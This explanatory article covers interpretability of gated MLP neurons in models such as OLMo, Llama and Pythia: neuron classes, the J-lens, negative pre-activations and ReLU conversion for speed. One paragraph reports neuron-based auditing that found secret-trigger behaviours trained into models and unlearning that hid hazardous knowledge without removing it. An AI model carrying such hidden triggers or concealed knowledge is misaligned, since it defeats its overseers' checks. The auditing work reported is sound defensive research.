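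The late shift towards depletion involves few depletion neurons. OLMo-7B has only 847, which would be less than 2% of the neurons in the last four layers even if all of them were there. The shift is mostly a change in the average cosine of neurons that fall below the threshold. Many orthogonal output neurons also lean towards enrichment or depletion, rather than clustering around a cosine of zero.

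Gerstner and Schütze connect the pattern with an existing account of how transformers process text, in which early-middle layers add related information to the representation of a subject and late layers remove information that isn't needed to predict the next token. The cosines fit this account because they rarely come close to 1. A neuron with a cosine of 1 would only amplify what it read, while one with a cosine of 0.6 adds something related but new. However, the researchers had not yet removed any neurons to test whether enrichment neurons add this related information to subjects.

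### Two vectors that check for one concept

The gate and up vectors of most neurons are close to orthogonal. Gerstner and Schütze found that the two vectors can still be different checks for the same concept, which they call double checking. Near-orthogonality therefore doesn't imply that most gated neurons combine two unrelated conditions, which would make them much harder to describe than ReLU neurons.

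The geometry is simple in two dimensions. Let the gate vector be (1, 0), the up vector (0, 1) and the concept's direction (1, 1). The gate and up vectors are at right angles, but each has a cosine of about 0.71 with the concept. These are the activations for three different streams:

| Residual stream | Gate | Up | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), the concept | 1 | 1 | 0.73 |
| (1, 0), half of the evidence | 1 | 0 | 0 |
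| (1, −1), mixed evidence | 1 | −1 | −0.73 |

If both vectors were (1, 0), the activation would be 0.73 in all three cases. With separate vectors, a strong positive activation requires both values to be positive, which happens in a quarter of the plane instead of half, so double checking makes the neuron more selective. The neuron still responds to mixed evidence, with an equally strong activation of the opposite sign. A ReLU model would need a second neuron to write in the opposite direction.

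The best example is an orthogonal output neuron in layer 29 of OLMo-7B that promotes the word "there". Its gate and up vectors have a cosine similarity of −0.03, yet both detect contexts that call for an expression of place. The neuron fires most strongly on "here or", where "there" is the obvious continuation.

Two weaker examples are a neuron that promotes "well" after "Oh" and one that promotes "these" where a phrase such as "these days" would fit. The cosines between their gate and up vectors are 0.48 and 0.50. These count as "near zero" under the 0.5 threshold, but in 4,096 dimensions, vectors with cosines this large have a lot in common. The "these" neuron also shows how arbitrary the class boundaries are. It counts as conditional depletion because the cosine between its gate and output vectors has a magnitude of 0.4992, and at 0.5 it would have counted as plain depletion.

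Nobody has counted how many neurons double-check. Near-zero cosines don't identify them, because two random directions in such a large space are almost always close to orthogonal. Counting them requires finding out what each vector detects, which Gerstner and Schütze did for only a small number of neurons.

### How the classes relate to the roles found in GPT-2

The roles that Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues found in GPT-2, such as prediction and suppression neurons, depend only on a neuron's output vector. Gerstner and Schütze looked for the same roles in OLMo-7B and could assign a role to fewer than 1% of its neurons: 1,319 prediction neurons, 410 suppression neurons, 1,000 partition neurons, two entropy neurons and four that act on attention heads. They set the threshold for partition neurons to produce exactly 1,000. As in GPT-2, the prediction and suppression neurons were mostly in the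 final layers.

The two schemes overlap only loosely. About 63% of the prediction neurons have orthogonal outputs, so they promote tokens by writing to a direction they don't read. All but one of the suppression neurons are in the orthogonal output or proportional change class. Both entropy neurons are conditional depletion neurons.

Gating also makes the old labels ambiguous, because a SwiGLU neuron that suppresses opening brackets when its activation is positive promotes them when its activation is negative. Gerstner and Schütze guessed the usual sign of each neuron's activation from the cosine between its gate and up vectors, but they warn that the guess is not very trustworthy. It is little better than chance when the two vectors are orthogonal.

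Depletion neurons, which write the opposite of what they read, seem to appear at different depths in gated and ungated models. In GPT-2 they are mostly in the early layers, and OPT's token detectors, which suppress the token they detect, are in the first half of the network. In the 12 gated models, depletion neurons appear in the late layers. Gerstner and Schütze conclude that models with gated activation functions have a quite different internal structure from older ones.

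The 12 gated models agree closely, including the two with GeGLU, so the choice between SiLU and GELU inside the gate probably doesn't explain the difference. The evidence that gating itself causes it is weaker, because the ungated models, GPT-2 and OPT, are older and had different training data. The OPT evidence also comes from activations and promoted tokens, so its detectors may not count as depletion neurons by their weights.

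### Reading an output vector through the later layers

In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap at Anthropic extended the work on neurons' outputs. They revisited three reasons researchers had turned away from neurons: single neurons fire on unrelated inputs, representations seem to change from layer to layer, and facts seem to be spread over many neurons. For all three, they examined what a neuron contributes to the model's output as well as what makes it fire. Their examples come from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a SwiGLU model.

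Voita and colleagues projected output vectors in OPT directly onto the vocabulary, which ignores what later layers do to those vectors. Shone and Dunlap instead used the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026).

A Jacobian is a table of sensitivities. Here it records how much each number in the final residual stream changes when one nudges each number in the stream at an earlier layer. These sensitivities depend on the text, so the lens uses their average over many prompts and token positions. The score of a token t for an output vector w is then

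score(t) = u_t · (J w)

where J is the average Jacobian for the layer and u_t is the row of the final matrix that produces the score for t.

Suppose a residual stream has two numbers, a neuron's output vector is (1, 0), and the final matrix uses the second number as the score for the token "John". Direct projection gives "John" a score of 0. But if adding (1, 0) to the stream changes the final layer's output by (0.2, 0.9) on average, the J-lens gives "John" a score of 0.9.

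Ranking all tokens by this score produces a readable list. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026), which applies the lens to directions in the residual stream, reports both the top and the bottom of the list. Both ends matter for a gated neuron because it promotes the lowest-scoring tokens when its activation is negative.

If a vector promotes a token in some texts and suppresses it in others, the two effects can cancel out in the average, and the lens shows nothing. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report in *Circuits Updates* that very noisy gradients from some token positions also corrupt the average. They group similar activations, fit a separate Jacobian to each group and combine the results with learned weights, which mostly discard the groups that give poor readings. In their tests, this version revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning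 more reliably.

### The "John" neuron

Neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active on a prompt about a password cracker and on another about the author of the fourth Gospel. The J-lens shows that the neuron adds "John" in both cases. The program is called John the Ripper, and the Gospel's traditional author is John. Anyone who saw only the prompts would probably call the neuron polysemantic, since security software and the New Testament have little in common.

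An existing automated description of when the neuron fires doesn't mention John. Tools that use only positive activations would miss the connection too. When this neuron's gate is open, its up value is negative, so its activation is negative and it adds a negative multiple of its output vector. "John" is therefore at the bottom of the ranking for the output vector.

Shone and Dunlap then looked for neurons that contribute two unrelated concepts at once, and found this in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is a share of cases, so it doesn't translate directly into a share of neurons or poles.

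The lens only predicts what a neuron does, so they also intervened in the model by switching neurons off and by moving neurons' outputs to other layers. If a direction meant something different in each layer, an output would lose its meaning when moved. They found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. This supports a premise behind enrichment and depletion, because a neuron can only reinforce or cancel what earlier layers wrote if the layers use the same directions for the same things.

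Third, Shone and Dunlap found that they usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, which limits how much any one neuron can explain. Those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so Shone and Dunlap consider facts to be distributed across neurons but still readable.

### Rebuttal or redefinition?

The "John" neuron is still polysemantic by the usual definition. Bricken and colleagues defined polysemantic neurons as those that respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs. Shone and Dunlap measured how often neurons have mixed outputs, so the low rate they found doesn't refute the observation that neurons respond to such mixtures.

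Once we know what the neuron writes, we can see that its seemingly unrelated inputs are all texts in which "John" is a likely answer. Bricken and colleagues wanted a good unit of analysis to have readable conditions and readable effects that agree with each other, and this neuron may meet both requirements. For neurons like it, the original diagnosis of polysemanticity relied on inputs alone and didn't consider outputs.

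The 1% figure is also evidence against one way of packing concepts into neurons. Suppose each of four contexts, A, B, C and D, should be followed by a different token, and a model has two neurons, each of which can be +1 or −1. The first neuron's output vector raises the tokens for A and B and lowers those for C and D. The second neuron's output vector raises the tokens for A and C and lowers those for B and D.

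| Context | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Score of D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | +1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| B | +1 | −1 | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| C | −1 | +1 | 0 | −2 | 2 | 0 |
| D | −1 | −1 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Each neuron promotes two unrelated tokens every time, but the right token always scores highest. Two neurons thus handle four contexts, and neither has a clear meaning. If Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct relied heavily on such a code, mixed outputs should be common, but Shone and Dunlap found very few.

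However, the lens can reveal only some kinds of mixture. It describes every vector in terms of tokens, so it can miss a second contribution that no token describes, such as information about position or a signal to an attention head. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues built the lens to find concepts that a model is ready to put into words, which they describe as a small set on top of a much larger amount of automatic processing. A neuron could write one of these concepts along with something unrelated from the automatic processing, and still appear to write only the concept.

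Deciding whether two concepts are unrelated also takes judgement. "John" is one token but refers to a computer program in one text and an evangelist in another, so a strict judge could count two concepts. Cammarata faces the same problem with closely related idioms in two languages. Tigges and colleagues classify neurons by their role in the model's computation, and accept that some are polysemantic even by that standard.

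Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition, as the short research note *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* also stresses, so what the result means for superposition is a separate question. Likewise, a readable neuron is only weak evidence against superposition elsewhere in the model.

Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that superposition probably occurs in the residual stream but not among the neurons, because using it everywhere would create too much interference and the stream needs compression much more. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, the 458,752 neurons across 32 layers write to a stream of 4,096 dimensions, or 112 neurons per dimension, so their output vectors have to overlap even if each stands for a single concept. The low rate of mixed outputs fits this view, but Linsefors bases the argument mainly on theory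 and toy models. The paper also cites a finding that one method of splitting up a model's weights identifies fewer active MLP components than there are neurons.

### Using neurons as detectors and controls

In a companion post, Shone and Dunlap tested whether these readings are good enough to use. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose neurons based on their most activating passages, automated descriptions and J-lens readings. The chosen neurons detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adding the neurons' output vectors to the residual stream steered the models' behaviour about as well as trained methods did.

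The two results differ as one would expect if SwiGLU neurons are clearer on the output side than on the input side. Detection depends on when a neuron fires, while steering depends only on its output vector. The "John" neuron, for example, would be a poor detector of religious text because it also responds to password crackers. The comparison is loose, though, because the trained classifiers had the advantage of labels.

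Shone and Dunlap also compared the neurons of fine-tuned models with those of the originals. This helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that researchers had trained into the models, such as responses to a secret trigger. In models trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity, the neurons helped show how most of the tested methods seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Not every neuron needs to have one meaning for these uses, as long as enough neurons have a meaning that a search can find.

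### No matching test for ReLU or GELU

No published study seems to have measured how often ReLU or GELU neurons write two unrelated concepts at once. The J-lens needs only a model's gradients and its final matrix, so researchers could build one for OPT or Pythia and measure this. Without that comparison, the 1% figure can't show that SwiGLU neurons do this less often.

Earlier studies offer partial comparisons, and their results differ. Nearly all of GPT-2's late universal neurons have readable outputs, but these neurons are a small minority and unusually easy to interpret. In Bricken and colleagues' one-layer ReLU model, Claude's descriptions of neurons predicted which tokens the neurons promote only slightly better than chance. Direct projection should work well in that model because there are no later layers to alter a neuron's effect on the output. But the model has only 512 neurons,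 and a network that small may have to mix concepts within neurons whatever its activation function.

OPT's token detectors would be an awkward case for the test. The "school" detector fires on forms of one word and promotes "girl", "boy" and "district". It is easy to interpret from its inputs, but a judge who saw only the promoted tokens might well call them unrelated, because what connects them is that they can follow "school". Llama's "John" neuron has the opposite pattern, with varied inputs and a single output. Scoring only inputs would therefore favour the OPT neuron, and scoring only outputs would favour the Llama neuron, even if the activation function did not cause the difference.

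## What negative inputs do in OPT, Pythia and Llama

A ReLU neuron outputs zero whenever its pre-activation is negative, so anyone interpreting it can ignore the texts on which that happens. Many researchers treat neurons in GELU and SwiGLU models the same way, counting a neuron as active only when its pre-activation is positive and reading only the texts that activate it most strongly. This assumes that the small negative outputs of the smooth activation functions in these models help training but carry no information. In *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax*, Kong, Ning and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in GELU and SwiGLU models, with a ReLU model for comparison.

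Smooth activation functions preserve some of the differences between negative inputs, and in a SwiGLU neuron the up value can magnify them. For example, a gate value of −1.28 gives a SiLU output of −0.28, and multiplying by an up value of 5 gives an activation of −1.39.

### Neurons that don't follow a bell curve

Kong and colleagues concentrated on Wasserstein neurons, a small group that Sawmya, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Distances, Neuronal Entanglement, and Sparsity*, had found in every MLP layer they examined. Over a long text, most neurons' pre-activations roughly follow a bell curve, but those of Wasserstein neurons do not. The measurement has three steps:

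1. Record the neuron's pre-activation on every token. For a gated neuron, this is the gate value.
2. Rescale the values to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that only the shape of the distribution matters.
3. Sort the values and compare each with the value at the same rank in a standard normal distribution. The average gap is the Wasserstein distance.

As a formula,

W = ∫₀¹ |F⁻¹(z) − Φ⁻¹(z)| dz

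where F⁻¹(z) is the value that a share z of the neuron's rescaled pre-activations fall below, and Φ⁻¹(z) is the same for the normal distribution. In Llama-2-7B, a random neuron had a distance of 0.050 and a Wasserstein neuron had one of 0.524. For comparison, a neuron that only ever took two values, equally often, would have a distance of about 0.54. No natural threshold separates the two groups, so Kong and colleagues usually took the 1% of neurons in each layer with the largest distances.

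Wasserstein neurons also tend to have very different pre-activations for similar inputs. A second score, mapping difficulty, measures this by dividing the difference between two pre-activations by the distance between the two input vectors, averaged over many pairs. In each layer of Llama 3.1 8B, 80–91% of the neurons in the top 1% by one score are also in the top 1% by the other.

Sawmya and colleagues call such neurons entangled and see them as a sign of polysemanticity, which means responding to unrelated inputs. But an entangled neuron separates related inputs and could still have a single, clear function.

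### The negative side in OPT-1.3B and Pythia 1.4B

Kong and colleagues compared Wasserstein neurons from the second MLP layer of OPT-1.3B, which uses ReLU, and Pythia 1.4B, which uses GELU. The pre-activations depart from a bell curve among the positive values in the OPT neuron they plot and among the negative values in the Pythia neuron. They report that OPT has no comparable structure on the negative side.

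OPT and Pythia differ in other ways, but the activation function is a convincing explanation. OPT's ReLU maps every negative pre-activation to zero, so training cannot improve its predictions by arranging those values in a useful way, although it can in Pythia, which uses GELU.

Neuron 5176 in Pythia 1.4B can separate two tokens even when both give it negative inputs. The researchers took 1,000 random pairs of tokens and picked the ten that the neuron separated most, relative to how similar the inputs were. Most involved grammatical words, such as "for" and "the". In eight of the ten pairs, both pre-activations were negative, but one was much further below zero. GELU pushes the lower value almost to zero and leaves the other noticeably negative, so the two still differ when they reach the next matrix. Other Wasserstein neurons in the layer separate "and" from other tokens, or numbers from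 words.

Pairs with two negative values made up at least 30% of the most separated pairs in every layer of Pythia 1.4B except the first. This is weak evidence on its own because negative values are common. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) found that only about 25% of gate values are positive. If that were true of every neuron, more than half of random pairs would have two negative values.

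In Llama, the most separated pairs usually had one positive and one negative value. ReLU would preserve much of that separation, since it would set the negative value to zero and leave the positive one unchanged. Llama may therefore rely less on the negative range than Pythia does, although the criteria for selecting neurons and pairs were stricter for Llama.

### Giving a few neurons a ReLU-like cutoff

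To test whether models use the negative range, Kong and colleagues set the negative pre-activations of selected neurons to zero and left everything else unchanged. A selected SwiGLU neuron then computes its gate output as

SiLU(x) if x > 0, and 0 otherwise

This gives the neuron a ReLU-like cutoff, as in ReGLU. The positive side keeps SiLU's slight curve, but replacing that curve with ReLU's straight line barely affected the model.

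They measured the damage by perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, on Wikipedia text. They also applied the cutoff to neurons with the smallest Wasserstein distances, adding more until the damage matched that from 1% of Wasserstein neurons.

| Model | Share of neurons that doubles perplexity, largest distances first | Share of neurons with the smallest distances that matches the damage from the top 1% |
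|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2% | 35–40% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 2% | about 50% |
| Qwen3 8B Base | 5% | about 20% |

In Llama, 2% is about 287 of the 14,336 neurons in each layer. Random sets of the same size did far less damage, so a researcher who ignores the negative range will miss little about most single neurons but a great deal about a few. The range still matters in the other neurons, because the cutoff does serious damage when it covers a large enough share of them.

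Removing the positive outputs of Wasserstein neurons did more damage than removing the negative ones, so the positive range carries more information. Reversing the sign of the negative outputs did even more damage, raising perplexity from 6.50 to 2,277 when applied to the top 2% of neurons. Kong and colleagues conclude that the sign carries essential information. However, reversing an output of −0.28 changes it by 0.56, twice as much as setting it to zero, so the two interventions are not equally strong.

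### Grammar and other abilities

The researchers then tested grammar with two collections of sentence pairs, in which one sentence is grammatical and the other is not. A model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 50%. BLiMP has 67,000 pairs that cover many kinds of construction. TSE has about 350,000 pairs and covers only three:

- agreement between subject and verb
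- reflexive pronouns such as "themselves"
- words such as "ever", which normally need a negation ("no student has ever left", but not "the student has ever left")

The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after applying the cutoff to each set of neurons. The last column gives the average change across eight tests of other abilities, including science questions, reading comprehension and everyday reasoning.

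| Model | Neurons with the cutoff | BLiMP | TSE | Eight other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1% with the largest distances | −3.7 | −29.2 | −3.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40% with the smallest distances | +0.3 | +1.5 | −10.6 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 1% with the largest distances | −5.4 | −30.0 | −1.0 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 50% with the smallest distances | −0.5 | +2.6 | −8.1 |
| Qwen3 8B Base | 1% with the largest distances | −1.9 | −6.2 | −2.0 |
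| Qwen3 8B Base | 20% with the smallest distances | −1.2 | −2.4 | −1.7 |

In Llama and Mistral, the cutoff on Wasserstein neurons reduced TSE accuracy to about 55%, close to chance. The cutoff on the other neurons damaged perplexity equally, but it left grammar intact and did more harm to other abilities. The negative range therefore seems to serve different functions in the two sets of neurons.

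The link to grammar in general is weaker than the TSE scores suggest. Accuracy fell by only two to five points on BLiMP, which covers many more constructions than TSE. In Llama, the fall on BLiMP was no larger than the average fall on the eight other tests. In Qwen, the difference between the two sets of neurons was small on every test.

Other results from Llama also point to grammar, though. The cutoff made determiners, punctuation and auxiliary verbs harder to predict when applied to Wasserstein neurons than when applied to the other neurons, but not nouns, adjectives or ordinary verbs. It had the most effect in the early layers, and applying it in just the first four of Llama's 32 layers raised the error on words like "ever" by 20%.

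The evidence for GELU comes from Pythia 1.4B, where Kong and colleagues applied the cutoff to the same 5% of neurons at successive points in training. The cutoff damaged grammar more as those neurons' pre-activations moved further from a bell curve. Negative inputs therefore seem to matter in both GELU and SwiGLU models.

### What a list of top activations misses

A list of the texts that activate neuron 5176 most strongly would not show that the neuron separates "for" from "the", because the list would cover only the highest positive values and both words are usually far below those. To find that out, a researcher has to compare texts that produce slightly negative pre-activations with texts that produce very negative ones.

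Even a list of a SwiGLU neuron's strongest positive and negative activations can miss some of its behaviour. The depletion neuron for "again" in OLMo-7B usually makes the word less likely. But on about 17% of tokens, both of the neuron's readings show the residual stream pointing towards "again", and the gate value is negative. Gerstner and Schütze found that the strongest of these activations often come where "again" is a likely next word, as after "once", and that the neuron then makes the word more likely. This is the neuron's clearest behaviour, but these activations are too weak to appear among its strongest, and a ReLU gate would set them all to zero.

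One neuron can't show how common such cases are, and removal tests of double-negative activations in Qwen are more direct evidence.

Researchers can also miss a neuron by looking only at how often it is positive. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* describes a method for finding neurons that treat one language differently from the rest. It compares the full distribution of each neuron's gate output across languages, including negative values, whereas earlier methods compared only how often the output was positive. In Llama-3.1-8B, it found 188 neurons for English, 70% of which had a negative average on English text.

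Replacing these neurons' gate outputs with their averages for other languages raised the loss on English by 1.47. Doing the same to the 61 English neurons that an earlier method found raised it by only 0.004. The new method therefore found neurons important for English that the earlier one had missed.

But this does not show that the negative values carry the information. Setting the 188 neurons to zero raised the loss on English by only 0.011. Their gate outputs average 0.05 on English and 0.69 on other languages, so zero is close to their normal value for English. The damage came from raising the values to a level typical of other languages. These neurons seem to mark English by staying low, which a ReLU gate could also do. The cutoff experiment is stronger evidence about the negative range because it removed only negative values and still did serious damage.

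### An untrained cutoff and no matched ReLU model

The models in the cutoff experiment had no further training, so they could not adapt to the cutoff. The damage therefore shows that these trained models use the negative range, but not that a language model needs it.

*Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* shows that removing large gate outputs from a finished model can do much more harm than training without them. In 30-million-parameter SwiGLU models, removing these outputs after training raised the loss by 0.96, which multiplies perplexity by about 2.6, but models trained without them from the start had a loss only 0.004 higher than SwiGLU's. A model trained with a cutoff at zero might likewise learn grammar in some other way, as OPT must have done. Finished models can also recover much of their performance if they are trained further after a switch to ReLU.

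The same intervention can't test OPT, because ReLU already sets negative pre-activations to zero. Kong and colleagues therefore compare OPT and Pythia only by the shapes of their distributions. They have no ReLU model that matches Pythia or Llama in data, size and training, and they did not measure whether OPT's neurons are easier to interpret.

A ReLU neuron has a smaller range of behaviour to explain, but that doesn't guarantee a simpler model. If a GELU neuron makes one distinction among its positive values and another among its negative ones, a ReLU model might need two neurons to make both distinctions, even if each one were easier to describe. Researchers could test this with matched models, for example by comparing how many neurons a ReGLU model and a SwiGLU model use to separate the same pairs of grammatical words.

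## Putting ReLU back into language models for speed

To make a language model faster, engineers sometimes set negative neuron outputs to zero throughout the model, then train it further so that it can adapt. A neuron whose activation is exactly zero takes less compute to run. The resulting models also provide something close to a before-and-after test of what ReLU does to neurons in a large language model.

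### Why a zero saves time

If a neuron's activation is zero, the computer can skip loading its output vector from memory and multiplying by it. Loading takes longer than multiplying, because a model generates one token at a time and has to read its weights again for each. *ReLU Strikes Back* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2023), a study from Apple, cites an estimate that moving data takes about 99% of the time. In OPT-6.7B, about 97% of activations are zero, so a layer with 16,384 neurons needs only about 490 output vectors per token. Skipping the rest lowers the computation for the whole model from 6.6 billion to 4.5 billion operations per token.

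The computer has to know about a zero before it can skip anything, which limits the saving. Lomeli, Groudiev and colleagues (2026), in *Model Casting and Low-Parameter Gating*, work out the limit for gated layers. Of the layer's three equal-sized matrices, the computer always needs the whole gate matrix to find out which gate values are zero. If a share s of them are, it needs only a share 1 − s of the up and output matrices:

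speedup = 3 / (1 + 2(1 − s)) = 3 / (3 − 2s)

When 67% of the gate values are zero, the MLP layer needs 1.8 times less computation, and when 90% are zero, it needs 2.5 times less. The reduction could not exceed a factor of three even if nearly every gate value were zero.

### Relufication in two stages

Mirzadeh and colleagues first tested whether ReLU makes a model worse. They trained a 1.3-billion-parameter OPT model from scratch on 100 billion tokens with each of four activation functions: ReLU, GELU, SiLU and x · σ(8x), which lies between GELU and ReLU. The four models performed about equally well, but functions closer to ReLU produced more activations that were zero or negligible.

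Most existing models use an activation function other than ReLU, and retraining them from scratch is expensive. Mirzadeh and colleagues therefore converted models that were already trained, a process they call relufication. In the first stage, they replaced the activation function in every MLP layer with ReLU and trained the model on 30 billion more tokens. In the second stage, which used 50 billion tokens, they also put a ReLU after each normalisation step so that the attention and MLP layers receive inputs with many zeros. Accuracy in the table is the average over nine tests.

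| Model | MLP activations that are zero | Billion operations per token | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B (GELU) | 1% | 6.6 | 66.8% |
| after stage 1 | 94% | 4.1 | 65.2% |
| after stage 2 | 95% | 2.2 | 64.8% |
| Llama 7B (SwiGLU) | 0% | 6.6 | 68.4% |
| after stage 1 | 62% | 4.8 | 67.1% |
| after stage 2 | 65% | 2.9 | 66.4% |

With ReLU, Falcon used a third of its original computation and lost two percentage points of accuracy. Llama's saving was smaller because many more of its neurons stayed active.

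Stage 2 also affects interpretability, because each neuron then receives only the positive coordinates of the normalised residual stream. Two streams that differ only in their negative coordinates give it the same input, so its input vector no longer represents a single direction. Methods that compare input and output vectors, like Gerstner and Schütze's classification, would need rethinking for these models.

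The first stage may change the neurons less than the table suggests. The overall distribution of pre-activations in Falcon and Llama barely moved during the extra training, so Mirzadeh and colleagues could predict the share of zeros by counting how many pre-activations were already negative. If individual neurons also kept their pre-activations, ReLU only removed the small negative outputs and left each neuron firing on the same texts as before. The share of zeros in Falcon would then have risen from 1% to 94% without any neuron becoming easier to interpret. The evidence doesn't settle this, because the overall distribution can stay the same even if individual neurons start responding to different texts.

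### Neurons that stay active from one token to the next

Mirzadeh and colleagues found that about half of OPT-6.7B's neurons were still unused after 150 tokens. If a random 3% of neurons fired on each token, the share still unused after t tokens would be sᵗ, where s is the share of neurons that output zero on each token. For OPT-6.7B, that is 0.97¹⁵⁰, or about 1% after 150 tokens.

They used this overlap to reduce weight loading further. After the model had read 128 tokens, they alternated between stretches of normal generation and stretches that used only weights already loaded. Perplexity rose only slightly, but rose much more when they instead kept a random set of weights of the same size.

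The overlap could arise because a passage about cooking keeps activating the same cooking neurons. But it could also arise if some neurons were dead and others fired on almost any text. OPT has many dead neurons and some very active ones. *ReLU² Wins* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2024) reports that in the lower layers of an OPT model of about this size, the most active 20% of neurons account for more than 80% of activations.

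A smaller model from the same study is better evidence for the first explanation. Zhang and colleagues trained models with 1.3 billion parameters and found no clear group of frequently active neurons. In one of these models, in layers where about 7% of neurons were active, about 30% of a token's active neurons had also been active on the previous token, compared with about 7% expected by chance. Neighbouring tokens therefore seem to share active neurons because of what the text contains, although this doesn't show that a person could say what each neuron responds to.

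### Why ReLU on the gate is not enough

In *Turbo Sparse*, Song, Xie and colleagues (2024) examined why relufied Llama models keep so many active neurons. They counted about 40% of activations in Llama-2-7B as inactive before conversion, which must include values close to zero. In a version with ReLU on the gate, the share reached only 67%.

They traced this to the up value. ReLU on the gate zeroes a neuron's activation only when the gate value is negative. Many up values are also negative, and relufication leaves their distribution unchanged, but a negative up value still produces a large activation when the gate value is positive.

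Mirzadeh and colleagues had proposed a different remedy, shifted ReLU, which computes ReLU(x − b) and so sets every neuron whose gate value is below b to zero. With b = 1, they expected about 95% of activations in Llama to be zero. Song and colleagues measured 71% in a shifted-ReLU version of Llama-2-7B, which may have used a smaller shift.

ReGLU models can also exceed the relufied Llama's 67% zeros. The ReGLU model that Cetin and colleagues trained from scratch had 84% zeros even without a penalty on activations. The relufied Llama probably has fewer because it inherits gate values learned for SiLU.

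Song and colleagues applied ReLU to both readings and called the result dReLU:

dReLU(g, u) = max(0, g) · max(0, u)

Suppose a third of gate values and half of up values are positive, independently of each other. A ReGLU neuron is then active on 33% of tokens and a dReLU neuron on about 17%.

Here are the outputs for the same gate and up values as in the first section:

| Gate | Up | ReGLU | dReLU |
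|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | −3 | −6 | 0 |
| −1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | −3 | 0 | 0 |

Both factors in dReLU are zero or positive, so their product is never negative. A dReLU neuron therefore has one pole, like a ReLU neuron, and when active can only add a positive multiple of its output vector. A ReGLU neuron has two poles, because its up value can have either sign while the gate is open.

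This makes a dReLU neuron simpler to describe than other gated neurons, because it fires only when both readings are positive and the sign of its activation is not arbitrary. But a dReLU layer has less capacity. With equal parameters, it has half as many poles as a ReGLU layer and a third fewer than a ReLU layer.

Song and colleagues trained two models with 300 million parameters on 5 billion tokens, one with SwiGLU and one with dReLU, which removes negative activations. The dReLU model had a training loss of 3.154 and a perplexity of 28.45 on Wikipedia text, compared with 3.146 and 28.48 for the SwiGLU model. Models of this size, at least, seem able to do without negative activations if they train without them from the start.

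Converting a trained SwiGLU model is more disruptive. Llama's "John" neuron works through an open gate and a negative up value, which dReLU would set to zero. An engineer could first negate the neuron's up and output vectors, which leaves the SwiGLU model unchanged and makes the useful activations positive. But if a neuron uses both signs, the model would still lose one of that neuron's two roles until further training moved it to other neurons.

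Song and colleagues converted Mistral-7B and Mixtral-47B and trained each on 150 billion more tokens. Each block of Mixtral, a mixture-of-experts model, has eight alternative MLP layers, called experts, and uses two of them per token. On average, 90% of the neurons in the converted Mistral were inactive, as were 85% of those in each Mixtral expert in use. Mixtral therefore used just under 4% of its MLP neurons per token.

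With dReLU, the computer would normally have to calculate both readings to find all the zeros. Song and colleagues trained small predictors to predict which neurons would be active, so the computer could skip the rest entirely. The modified models usually generated text two to five times as fast as the originals, but the two versions ran on different software, which may explain part of the gain.

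### What the switch costs

Zhang and colleagues converted Llama-2 models from SwiGLU to ReGLU, and the converted models scored much worse. The average score of the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, fell from 69.56 to 63.48 over six tests. The table also includes results from the conversions by Mirzadeh and colleagues (first stage only) and by Song and colleagues. The studies used different tests, so only the changes in score can be compared, and only roughly.

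| Converted model | New function | Further training, in tokens | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | ReGLU | 5 billion | 54.7 | 51.7 |
| Llama-2 13B | ReGLU | 5 billion | 57.9 | 56.1 |
| Llama-2 70B | ReGLU | 5 billion | 69.6 | 63.5 |
| Llama 7B | ReGLU | 30 billion | 68.4 | 67.1 |
| Mistral 7B | dReLU | 150 billion | 61.6 | 63.7 |
| Mixtral 47B | dReLU | 150 billion | 69.3 | 71.8 |

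The models with more training after the switch lost less, which fits Zhang and colleagues' conjecture that 5 billion tokens were too few for the 70B model. About half of that model's drop came from GSM8K, a test of school mathematics problems, where its score fell from 54 to 36, while the 13B model's score rose from 11 to 16. Zhang and colleagues trained the converted models on text from Wikipedia, Stack Overflow and the Pile, a large mixed collection. They did not train an unconverted Llama on the same text for comparison, so some of the drop could come from the new data rather than from ReLU.

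The choice of training data can also make a conversion look better than it is. Song and colleagues trained the models further on text that included mathematics and code, then fine-tuned them on data that included mathematical word problems. The converted Mistral gained almost 11 points on GSM8K. Its average over the other five tests was 66.2, compared with 66.1 for the original. The result still shows that a 7-billion-parameter model can use dReLU without getting worse, but it doesn't show that dReLU improves the model.

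Models trained from scratch avoid this problem. Zhang and colleagues compared four activation functions in models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, and Cetin and colleagues compared three in models with 1.5 billion parameters trained on 30 billion tokens. Each study kept the parameter count and data the same across its models. The two studies used different tests, so the scores are comparable only within a column.

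| Function | Zhang and colleagues | Cetin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| SwiGLU | 50.5% | 47.1% |
| ReGLU | 50.4% | 46.4% |
| ReLU | 48.9% | 46.6% |
| Squared ReLU | 50.5% | not tested |

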